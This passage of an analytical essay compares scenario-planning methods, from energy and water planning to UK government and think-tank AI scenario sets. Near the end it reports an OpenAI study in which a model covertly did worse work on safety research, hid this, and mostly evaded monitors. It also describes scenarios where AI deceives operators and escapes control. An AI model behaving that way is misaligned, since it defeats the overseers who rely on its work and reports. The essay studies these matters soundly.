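A companion document, also titled *Future Energy Scenarios* (NESO, 2024), shows how much the range of heat pump projections narrowed. In the 2023 scenarios that reached net zero, Britain had between 2.6 million and 13.3 million heat pumps by 2035. In the 2024 pathways it had between 7.9 million and 9.0 million, a range about a tenth as wide. Yet actual installations in 2023 were lower than in Falling Short, that year's slowest scenario. The planners slowed the early growth of heat pumps in response, but the lowest 2024 pathway still had three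 times as many by 2035 as the lowest of the 2023 net zero scenarios.

NESO attributes much of the general narrowing to the removal of the speed axis. This is strong evidence that an axis affected which futures the exercise showed, but other changes made at the same time make its effect hard to isolate. New economic models also narrowed the results, and every pathway now followed the government's sales targets for electric cars. Planners also raised their forecast for data centres, which added more than 20 terawatt-hours to each pathway's demand in 2050.

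### How a missing scenario can change a power line

The scenarios have a formal role in network planning. From 2015 the energy regulator, Ofgem, required National Grid to submit its proposed scenarios every January. National Grid used them to identify where the gas and electricity networks might need investment, and the government relied on analysis based on them when deciding how much backup power to buy. A 2018 National Grid presentation lists another use, the Network Options Assessment, which recommended transmission projects each year.

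That assessment used a rule called least worst regret. Regret is the extra cost of choosing one option when another would have been better in a particular scenario. Planners find the largest regret for each option and choose the option for which it is smallest. Here are invented regrets, in millions of pounds, for a line that would bring wind power south from Scotland:

| Option | Fast wind growth | Moderate growth | Slow growth |
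|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |

With all three scenarios, the largest regret is £60 million for building and £100 million for waiting, so the planners build. If they drop the fast scenario, as National Grid dropped Accelerated Growth, the largest regret from waiting falls to £40 million and they wait. If they drop the slow scenario instead, building appears to carry no risk. The rule depends only on the largest regret for each option, so one extreme scenario can determine the choice.

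This makes it plausible that the changing axes affected what Britain built, but in its accounts of those changes the operator does not name a power line that it approved, delayed or cancelled as a result. The documents show that planners tested real investments against the scenarios, which is the middle grade of evidence. The best grade would require rerunning an old network assessment with the previous year's axes and the same costs and models. Comparing one year's decisions with the next year's cannot settle the question, because costs, laws or policies had usually changed along with the axes.

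## Studies of what scenario methods leave out, 2005 to 2026

Researchers can isolate the effect of a scenario method by applying different methods to the same material, but few have done so. In a 2009 paper, the futurists Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz complained that hardly anyone had studied how the choice of method affects what people learn, and they reported a small trial of their own. FoAM's *Scenario methods*, a wiki page by a network of artists and researchers, quotes their complaint.

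### The same material, four methods

Curry and Schultz took material that the Carnegie UK Trust had gathered on the future of civil society (charities, campaigns and voluntary groups) in Britain and Ireland to 2025. A shorter version of their paper appears in *CLA 2.0*, edited by Inayatullah and Milojević (2015). They held two workshops with colleagues from their consultancy and a few guests, and tried two methods in each:

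| Method | Starting point | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Two-axis grid | Two critical uncertainties | A fragile state that marginalises minorities; networks that form around popular causes; a coffee-house culture of overlapping communities; a national identity that the state negotiates with ethnic and religious groups |
| Causal layered analysis | Common sayings about the subject | Civil society as guardian of future generations and of nature; local communities rebuilt with digital tools; charities that must earn a hearing from officials |
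| Manoa | Three developments that have barely begun | One world of very long lives, constant surveillance and new kinds of spirituality |
| Archetypes | Ready-made types of future | Continued growth; a disciplined, exclusive society; a green society; a high-technology society; a spiritual society |

One axis of the grid was whether institutions work from the top down or the bottom up, and the other was whether people think in terms of "my identity" or "our identity". All four of the grid's worlds describe a whole nation, while causal layered analysis gave one international future, one national and one local. In that method, participants collect sayings such as "By 2025 no-one will be volunteering for anything", look for the systems and beliefs beneath them, then replace a belief and build a future on the new one. For example, participants began with the European idea that civil society protects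 people from powerful interests, then considered Confucian ideas, which led them to a world where officials listen only to organisations that do excellent work.

The Manoa method, which Schultz had developed in Hawaii, produced the strangest details. Older people stop retiring, so younger ones wait longer for promotion, and living without surveillance becomes a luxury. Neither longer lives nor surveillance appears in the summaries of the grid's four worlds. Participants found those worlds coherent but had "few flashes of insight" as they filled them in.

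Curry and Schultz also noticed that the identity axis was nearly the same as one from an unrelated project for a development charity. If consultants reuse favourite axes with different clients, several organisations may make the same omissions while believing they worked independently.

The trial was too small to rank the methods. Manoa began with the newest developments on the Trust's list, so the material was not quite the same for all four methods. There was time to write only one Manoa scenario and no time for the sixth archetype, collapse. Still, the same consultancy could find things in an afternoon, in the same material, that the grid omitted.

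Curry and Schultz recommend combining methods. Teams that like the grid could borrow a question from causal layered analysis and ask who is privileged and who goes unheard in each quadrant. This question gave clearer answers than the usual one about winners and losers.

### Imagined futures seem more likely

Combining methods usually means more scenarios, and imagining more scenarios can lead people to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Philip Tetlock, the critic of the Global Trends reports, described this problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Econlib (2006), he had political experts imagine in detail how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities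 for Canada added up to 158%.

Detailed stories probably caused this. An expert pictures Quebec leaving Canada, the Maritime provinces trying to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considering closer ties with the United States. Each step is easy to believe, and keeping the other possibilities in mind becomes tiring.

The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The worst results came from "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas, when they judged their own specialty. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd scenarios. This is awkward for scenario teams, who would want to invite open-minded specialists.

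The choice of cases may partly explain the loss of accuracy. Canada stayed together, so experts who took its break-up more seriously became less accurate. The same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have made experts more accurate. But the total of 158% is an error in either case, because the probabilities should add up to 100% whatever happens.

Each scenario added to a set may therefore seem more likely than it is, and may do little to lower the probabilities of the others. Suppose a planner gives one scenario a 40% chance when the probabilities for the whole set add up to 158%. Dividing by 1.58 lowers it to about 25%, which might change how much the planner spends on preparing for it. Dividing corrects the total, but the most vivid scenario keeps its advantage. The problem is smaller if planners only want to know where a plan would fail, since they don't need probabilities for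 that.

Analysts who follow Horowitz and Tetlock's advice to attach probabilities to scenarios therefore need a precaution. They could estimate the probabilities before writing the stories, or at least check the total afterwards. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and other researchers taught some participants to imagine new futures and to keep their probabilities from totaling more than 100%.

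### Morphological analysis, step by step

A team can also list every combination of outcomes first, then write stories for only a few. The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed this approach, called morphological analysis, in the 1940s. According to FoAM, Bishop and colleagues put it in the same family as the two-axis grid in their 2007 survey.

The water company from the earlier examples could use it as follows. First, it lists its uncertainties and their possible outcomes: rainfall (dry or wet), population (growing or shrinking), desalination (cheap or dear) and the farmers upstream (drawing less water or more). That makes 16 combinations. Next, it takes each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties and asks whether both could hold at once. There are 24 such pairs. Suppose the managers reject two of them, both involving rainfall:

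| | Growing | Shrinking | Cheap | Dear | Farmers draw less | Farmers draw more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Rejected | Possible |
| **Wet** | Possible | Possible | Rejected | Possible | Possible | Possible |

They then strike out every combination that contains a rejected pair. Each rejected pair removes four combinations. Eight remain, and the managers choose a few to write up.

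Together, the rejections removed every combination in which desalination is cheap and farmers draw less water, although nobody had said the two were incompatible. In the combinations that remain, desalination is cheap only if the region is dry, and farmers in a dry region always draw more. The managers therefore lost the future in which the reservoir would waste the most money. Both rejections were doubtful, because cheap desalination could come from abroad, as in the earlier example, and the government might buy the farmers' water rights after a drought.

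The list of uncertainties, the outcomes allowed for each, the rejected pairs and the final choice all depend on judgement. Unlike in a workshop discussion, managers have to record the pairs they reject, so a critic can restore a pair and see which futures return. The work also stays manageable as the list grows, since ten uncertainties with three outcomes each make 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs to judge. However, checking pairs misses cases where three outcomes are compatible two at a time but not all together. Cross-impact balance, the scoring method from the climate section, considers several influences together but requires more from the experts.

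### Four scenarios out of sixteen

If the two poles of an axis are not real opposites, a grid leaves out more than it seems to. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a grid about digital technology that Bodrožić and Adler published in 2022. One axis ran from active public policy, in which the state builds new systems, to laissez-faire. The other ran from managing work as business processes to managing it through communities and collaboration.

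A government can be active in some areas and leave others alone, and a company can use both styles of management. Roth and colleagues therefore turn each pole into a separate yes-or-no question. Four questions give 16 combinations:

| | Processes only | Collaboration only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Active policy only** | Digital authoritarianism | Digital democracy | Omitted | Omitted |
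| **Laissez-faire only** | Digital oligarchy | Digital localism | Omitted | Omitted |
| **Both** | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| **Neither** | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

The original grid includes four of the 16 combinations and leaves out 75% of them. Roth and colleagues think some of the omitted combinations could be critical. In one, an entrepreneurial state competes with private companies in an otherwise laissez-faire economy, and companies combine both styles of management. This is plausible, since in 2025 the Trump administration bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel while trying to stop American states from regulating AI. The row marked "Neither" also matters, because it can include a centrally planned economy, which lies beyond the active end of the original policy axis.

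This is the fault of a bundled axis, but it is hard to spot because the two poles sound like opposites. Shell's Mountains and Oceans had the same fault, with governments in charge in one scenario and markets in the other. Readers can easily test any grid for it by asking whether both poles of an axis could be true at once, and whether both could be false.

Roth and colleagues argue from a single example and do not test whether any of the 12 omitted futures would have changed a decision. Yes-or-no questions also lose information about degree, so a dry year and the worst drought in history would count as the same outcome. Because all four questions come from the old axes, unfolding the grid cannot reveal an uncertainty that its designers never considered. Roth and colleagues call the combination in which every answer is no the "null scenario", and it at least reminds users that something outside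 the four questions may shape the future.

### Axes from a plan's failures

Unlike these methods, scenario discovery is meant to calculate which uncertainties matter most for a team's decision. David Groves and Robert Lempert of RAND proposed it in 2007, and Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed it further in 2010. Analysts begin with a plan and decide what would count as failure. They run the plan through a computer model in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs, and then look for a few conditions that most of the failures share.

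The search works by trimming. The computer starts with the whole range of every input and repeatedly cuts off a thin slice where failures are rare, so that the remaining region contains more and more failures. Two numbers describe a region. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it, and density is the share of futures inside it that are failures. (Coverage here has nothing to do with pair coverage.)

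Suppose the water company decides not to build the reservoir and runs that plan through 1,000 futures. It runs short of water in 200 of them:

| Conditions | Futures in the region | Failures in the region | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall at least 10% below normal | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
| The same, with dear desalination | 190 | 150 | 75% | 79% |
| The same, with fast population growth too | 90 | 85 | 43% | 94% |

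Each added condition raises density and lowers coverage. The managers might choose the second row, which covers three quarters of the failures with two easily understood conditions. Rainfall and the price of desalination would then become the axes. Population, which beat upstream farming in the managers' earlier vote, drops out because it adds too little. The calculation identifies dry weather with expensive desalination, a combination the managers did not consider when they voted.

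The best-known real case has the same structure. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. Groves and Lempert used a model to test the agency's existing plan in many different futures, and counted the plan as failing if the total cost of water supply and shortages was too high. Three conditions explained most of the failures: a large fall in rainfall, a large effect of climate change on imported water, and less rain soaking through to the groundwater. Workshop participants would surely have thought of drought, but they could easily have missed the change in how much rain reaches the groundwater.

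Analysts choose the futures to cover the range of each input, so many of the futures may combine inputs in very unlikely ways. The share of futures in which a plan fails is therefore not its chance of failing. Analysts also choose what counts as failure, and a lower limit on cost would produce more failures and perhaps different conditions for failure. A different plan would have its own weak points. Scenario discovery therefore finds the axes for one decision, and an organisation with several decisions to make may need several sets of axes.

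The biggest drawback is the need for a model. A water agency can calculate how rainfall affects its supplies, but nobody has an equally good model of whether an ally will impose tariffs or a government will fall. Models also leave out variables. If the agency's model holds upstream farmers' share of the river at its present level, no number of runs will show that the farmers are the main danger. Shell's energy model had this problem and could not accommodate the shale boom. The ranges can also be too narrow, because someone must still decide how dry the driest future should be.

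### Software that writes the stories

In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) describe software that builds scenarios by combining possible events, including political events that are hard to put into equations. They point out that morphological analysis and cross-impact balance find acceptable end states but don't explain how the world would reach them.

The analyst describes the present and lists events, with what each one requires and changes. For example, a country might need to mass its forces before it can attack. The analyst also states what each actor wants, which outcomes should distinguish one scenario from another (the axes, in effect) and how many events a story may contain. The software then searches all the permitted sequences. It rejects stories in which actors act without a reason, events are unconnected, nothing the organisation cares about changes, or the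 outcome is the one everybody expects. It keeps one story for each remaining outcome, however likely that story is, so different routes to the same outcome count as one story.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried this on China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, and since each pair may or may not be at war, there are 32,768 possible outcomes. With 65 types of event and at most five events in a story, the software found eight outcomes in about eight seconds. Five pairs went to war in at least one of them:

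| Pair at war in the scenarios | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | At war from February 2022 |
| Iran and Israel | Exchanged strikes in 2024 and 2025 |
| Iran and the United States | Exchanged strikes in June 2025 |
| Iran and Ukraine | Did not fight |
| Russia and the United States | Did not fight |

None of the other ten pairs fought. A random choice of five pairs would have had about a 2% chance of including all three that fought. Global Trends 2040, written at about the same time, left out the war in Ukraine.

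The comparison overstates the software's skill because its designers already knew which wars had happened. They chose six countries that include every party to those wars, and wrote the list of events themselves. They set most of their thresholds for reading the news using data from 2020, which reduces the benefit of hindsight but does not remove it. A well-informed person in January 2021 would also have named Iran and Israel, or Russia and Ukraine, as likely enemies. Some of the stories are also odd. In one, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support before Russia attacks, whereas Iran actually supplied Russia with drones.

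The limit on the number of events leaves futures out in a new way, because an outcome that takes too many events can't appear. Russia's war in Ukraine and the American strikes on Iran overlapped in June 2025, but no story of five events could include both. When the researchers allowed seven events, the number of outcomes rose to 11, including one with both conflicts.

A second trial covered disruptions to four shipping routes. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included container ships diverting around Africa, as they did from December 2023, but the real ships were avoiding attacks in the Red Sea, not a blocked canal as in the scenario. Tesla, Volvo and others stopped production lines in Europe in January 2024 because parts arrived late. The scenarios did not include these stoppages, the consequence that would have mattered most to a manufacturer. Reaching them would have taken more than five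 events. Of the 11 outcomes the researchers counted across all four routes, three occurred.

In January 2024, after drought had cut the number of ships using the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk began moving some of its cargo across Panama by train. The analysts' list of events included no railway, so the software could not have produced that story even with a much higher limit.

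## AI scenario sets built from many axes, 2023 to 2026

Two teams have applied morphological analysis to AI and published enough detail about their methods to show which futures they dropped. One was in the British government and the other was at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Each began with more axes than a grid can hold and ended with five scenarios.

### Five axes and an expert vote

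British officials wrote their first set of AI scenarios quickly to inform the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team listed 27 uncertainties and clustered them into five axes. Each axis had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team then tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted on which were diverse and interesting enough to write up.

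The capability axis runs from gradual improvement to an early general intelligence that sets its own goals. Access runs from control by a few large companies to a world of start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and change. The other three axes are the safety of AI systems, how much people use them, and how far countries cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every axis:

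| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The set's pair coverage is 60%, or 24 of the 40 pairs of poles, if 4 and 5 count as high, 1 and 2 as low, and 3 as neither. Counting every 3 as high would raise the total to 30. Five scenarios with every axis at a pole could have covered as many as 38. Half of the 16 missing pairs are missing because no scenario scores above 3 on cooperation.

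Access and safety have an almost perfect negative correlation of −0.94 (−1 would mean that one always falls in exact proportion as the other rises). Both scenarios with open access are unsafe, and all three with controlled access are safe. The experts consulted by the Government Office for Science thought open access and low safety fitted together because open models are easier for criminals to misuse and harder for the authorities to monitor. They also saw a counterargument, that open models let more people look for faults. A minister deciding whether to restrict open models would have found no scenario in which they were safe, and none in which a large company's closed model was the danger.

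The set also had no future in which people made heavy use of unsafe AI. The nearest scenario from 2023 was "Wild West", where safety is poor and use is moderate. The experts had expected the public and businesses to distrust unsafe systems and use them less. However, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's revision of the set, reports that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, although developers still had no method for making models reliably do what their operators intend.

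None of the five scenarios included superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms every human at every mental task. The Government Office for Science listed it as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030, and suggested using it as a sudden shock to test a plan. This was more useful than the National Intelligence Council's boxes of surprises because officials had instructions for using it.

### Scenarios without British policy

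Cooperation was low or middling in all five scenarios because the Government Office for Science deliberately left out a favourable world with high cooperation. The consistency check had not ruled out such a world, since the experts thought that high cooperation went well with controlled access, safe systems and wide use. The office wanted officials to test new policies against the scenarios, so it wrote them as if the British government took no new action. Most of its experts thought that good outcomes would require government action, so it included no scenario that was "largely benign or favourable".

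The climate panel's member governments imposed a similar rule in 1996, for much the same reason. The British rule is narrower because it still lets foreign governments act in the scenarios. In the 2026 set, for instance, the US government takes control of access to the most advanced systems.

The rule works better for officials who write AI policy than for the rest of government. For someone planning hospitals, another department's regulation is an outside uncertainty, much like the price of drugs. A policy-free scenario set holds that uncertainty fixed and leaves out futures in which Britain regulates AI badly, for example by banning a useful medical tool or approving a dangerous one. The office itself called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

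### The revision of June 2026

By 2026 AI had improved so much that the office rewrote every scenario. It kept the method and the policy-free rule but made the effect on jobs a separate, sixth axis, because the old axis for use had mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. It also renamed safety "security". These are the scores in the headings of the Government Office for Science's narratives, which differ slightly from some of its charts and from an annex:

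| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Augmented Growth is the new favourable scenario, added to balance risks with opportunities. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people remain involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. The new jobs axis makes this future easier to describe because a scenario can combine high adoption with low displacement.

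The scenario also comes close to breaking the policy-free rule. In it, security is good partly because allies, "including the EU and Five Eyes nations", have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries, and could hardly help to establish international standards without adopting a policy. The climate panel had the same problem with its B1 scenario.

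Adding a good future did not make the set more varied overall. The new set covers 34 of 60 pairs (57%), and on the five axes that both sets share, the total fell from 24 pairs to 23. The new set gained several important pairs, including high cooperation with good security, and wide use with poor security. Access and security are also less strongly correlated than before, at about −0.18. Take-Off has the dangerous closed system that was missing in 2023, but the only scenario with wide-open access is still insecure.

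Most of the losses are at the top of the capability axis. In 2023 two scenarios, Knife's Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI, scored 5 for capability. Knife's Edge had a safety score of 4, and Unpredictable Advanced AI had low use. The Government Office for Science merged them into Take-Off and cut the safety score to 1, because it wanted the scenario to be clearly about AI that escapes human control. The old safety score had been hard to reconcile with the story of Knife's Edge, in which one system might have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. But Take-Off is now the only scenario with a capability score above 3. An official planning for the most capable AI has only that scenario to use, in which systems deceive their operators, half of the displaced workers find no new job and countries are locked in an arms race. The set has no scenario in which very capable AI stays under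 control, or in which businesses and the public are slow to adopt it.

The office's scenarios generally assume that higher capability brings higher adoption, on the grounds that more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. The office acknowledges that adoption could stay low if access is limited or if legal and cultural obstacles persist. British companies provide some evidence that it could. In 2026, after three years of very rapid technical progress, only about a quarter of them used AI, and in those that did, fewer than a third of employees used it.

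The Government Office for Science lists Britain's continued access to the leading models among the conditions for its scenarios with more adoption and displacement. In the Transformation Economy narrative, that access may depend on political alignment, and in Take-Off it is delayed by several months. But no scenario begins with Britain rebuilding its economy around American AI and then being cut off, which seems an obvious risk for a British government to consider.

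### A low pole that events overtook

The bottom of the capability axis is a slowdown in which AI systems in 2030 help scientists but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". The office published this on 15 June 2026.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the agents' independence, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

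A month later OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for multiplying whole numbers. Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that they need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. The mathematician David Harvey (October 2026) noted that experts had widely believed n log n was the minimum. At least in mathematics, AI had passed a limit that two of the five scenarios place in 2030.

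The rest of the low pole may still hold. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and the Government Office for Science says that hard-to-check work, such as designing experiments, is much more difficult. Its framework, though, places mathematics far beyond expert level in the middle of the capability axis, alongside the ability to do most remote jobs. By the autumn AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics while its performance elsewhere remained uneven. A single capability score combines skill at easily checked work with skill at hard-to-check work. The set needs a scenario in which progress slows from the level of late 2026, leaving AI able to settle famous conjectures but not reliable enough to run an office.

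The middle of the axis also looks low. The Government Office for Science cites METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete by itself, judged by how long the task takes a person. At a 50% success rate, this rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Even at the slower pace the office uses elsewhere, doubling every seven months, AI would reach a month's work (about 160 hours) in the spring of 2028. Yet in the two scenarios where progress "continues", systems complete tasks of "a month or longer" in 2029 or 2030. By this measure, the scenarios of continued progress could easily describe a slowdown, though "or longer" leaves some room and the office warns that METR's figures come mainly from software and are a poor guide to messier work.

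### What the health department did with the set

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the first set to test policies and that demand is regular, though the office has an interest in saying so. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its current strategies and find where they might fail.

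The department decided that the question for hospitals and care homes was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist, so it stopped varying AI capability and kept three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each further into the future and interviewed doctors, regulators, academics and AI companies to check that the scenarios were credible.

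The choice was reasonable, and the autumn's events support it. But by dropping the two low-capability scenarios, the department also excluded outcomes on other axes. All three remaining scenarios score 4 or 5 for adoption, and none scores above 3 for access. On these scores, the department tested its strategies only in scenarios with rapid AI adoption, although in both discarded scenarios the public resists AI in healthcare and other fields. It also lost the only scenario in which a hospital could choose freely among cheap open models that nearly match the best closed ones. The department could have kept Open Frontier and raised its capability score.

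This is the middle grade of evidence because officials tested real strategies against the scenarios, but the example includes no plan that the department changed as a result.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a question with a yes-or-no answer:

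| Factor | The answer is yes if... |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably plans and completes well-defined office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
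| Narrow American lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating rivalry | Washington and Beijing both launch huge projects to win a decisive advantage |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits |

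These definitions are much more precise than the British ones, and anyone can check later whether the answer to most of the questions was yes. The drawback is that a twofold acceleration of research counts the same as none.

The Centre left mass adoption and job losses out of its nine factors because it classed both as results of other factors, chiefly how capable and autonomous AI becomes. Like the British officials, it expected adoption to follow capability. It also left out a public backlash, a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan, because it saw them as causes that act through the nine factors.

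Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The team looked at small groups of answers and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The Centre for Future Generations describes four such rules:

| Discarded combination | The Centre's reason | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, and no method of alignment | Less capable AI makes alignment a less critical concern | 128 |
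| No automated research, and escalating rivalry | AI would not become a national security priority | 128 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow American lead, and no safety agreement | The first two can't both be true without an agreement | 64 |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Scenarios with misuse are more useful to policymakers | 128 |

Some combinations break more than one rule, and the four rules together would leave 210 combinations. The team then grouped these into ten storylines by discussing which ones a policymaker most needed, so the biggest reduction came from judgement rather than the rules.

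The first two rules apply only to the 256 combinations without automated research and, strictly applied, leave 64 of them. Taken literally, the alignment rule is odd because it keeps only worlds where somebody has solved alignment before automating research. The Centre presumably meant that the answer to the alignment question matters little in worlds without automated research, and that it need not write both versions. That reading also leaves 64 distinct worlds.

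The rule about front-runners causes a larger omission, because under the Centre's definitions it removes every future where China leads by a year or more and there is no safety agreement. An American front-runner would contradict a narrow American lead, but a Chinese one would not, since the Centre counts any American lead of less than a year as narrow, even when American companies are behind. This omission has not mattered in 2026, because American companies still have the strongest models. But the Government Office for Science warned that China could overtake the United States if progress slows.

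### The rules against the events of 2026

By the Centre's definition, AI research was probably not yet automated in late 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The Centre wanted to measure something slightly different, but the estimate suggests that the threefold threshold was still some way off. If so, the real world was in the half of the combinations from which the two rules had removed three out of four.

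It also had neither automated research nor a reliable method of alignment, a combination that the alignment rule, taken literally, discards. That was already true when the Centre wrote the rule. A stronger objection is that alignment may not have mattered less in such a world. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, but about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This caused no deaths, and the Centre was thinking of far more powerful systems. But a company that relies on AI for safety research has a serious alignment problem well before that research is fully automated.

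The Centre's reason for the rivalry rule was weaker. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so AI was already a national security priority when the Centre chose its rules. The Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that higher capabilities were driving arms-race dynamics "as we see today". The rule might still hold under its strict definition, which requires both governments to spend more than $10 billion, nationalise companies or form far-reaching partnerships with them. But using it to decide which worlds to write stories about was a mistake that a careful planner could have avoided in 2024.

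The published stories show the effects of this rule. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells all five of its scenarios year by year. In "The Plateau", AI meets technical limits, and talk of an arms race has largely faded by 2027. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate, and Beijing stops short of a full-blown race because AI agents are not yet decisive in war. Serious rivalry comes with fast progress in this set, whereas the British set includes "Open Frontier", where capability is low but the world has split into American and Chinese spheres, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems.

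The Centre called the fourth combination, powerful open models without large-scale misuse, plausible but left it out to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Its written rule appears to contain a mistake, because it excludes open models with failed guardrails, the combination the Centre says it wanted to keep. The guardrails in its definition are also those on closed models, so whether they hold indicates little about how people use open ones.

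Events in 2026 were closer to the future the Centre omitted than to the one it kept. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) described a marked rise in attacks since September, as reported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, and the agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. These attacks were real misuse, but the Centre that chose the scenarios had set its threshold at more than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or a 3% change in an election result.

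The written scenarios include some of the omitted future. In "A Bright Winter", one of two endings to The Plateau, open models keep prices low while large organisations defend themselves well against a rise in cybercrime. The open models in this ending are mostly older or smaller versions, so it does not show what happens when the most powerful models are free to download. European governments have to decide how to handle that situation, and the Centre's scenarios were meant to help them.

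### Nine factors become two axes

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* builds on nine factors but introduces its five scenarios with only two variables, which are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant developer or several competitors lead it. Özcan and colleagues draw these as the axes of a diagram and admit that they are "not precisely defined". The team chose the axes after writing the stories, which is the second way of using a grid that Ramirez and Wilkinson described. The diagram omits alignment, open models and the safety agreement, which are still in the stories, so an official who looks only at the diagram will conclude that speed and concentration matter most.

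Each scenario has two endings, which restores some variety. The Centre for Future Generations had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Members of its group of 20 outside experts objected and described a long standoff between several powers, so the Centre wrote both endings. It also added a less centralised ending to its fastest scenario after the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive open models. Discussion with critics therefore added futures that the systematic part of the method had not produced.

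The Centre kept people with direct ties to the AI industry out of its expert group to avoid commercial influence. The group included two writers of *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a single storyline, and the Centre used that forecast's estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Two other advisers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, also advised on the revised British set, and the Centre used the first British set to support its choice of method. When both sets link open models with danger, or expect adoption to rise with capability, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

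## AI futures told as one storyline or on two axes, 2025 and 2026

Two of the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations had already taken a different approach in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* tells a single story of how AI might become superhuman within a few years, without choosing axes or listing combinations. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

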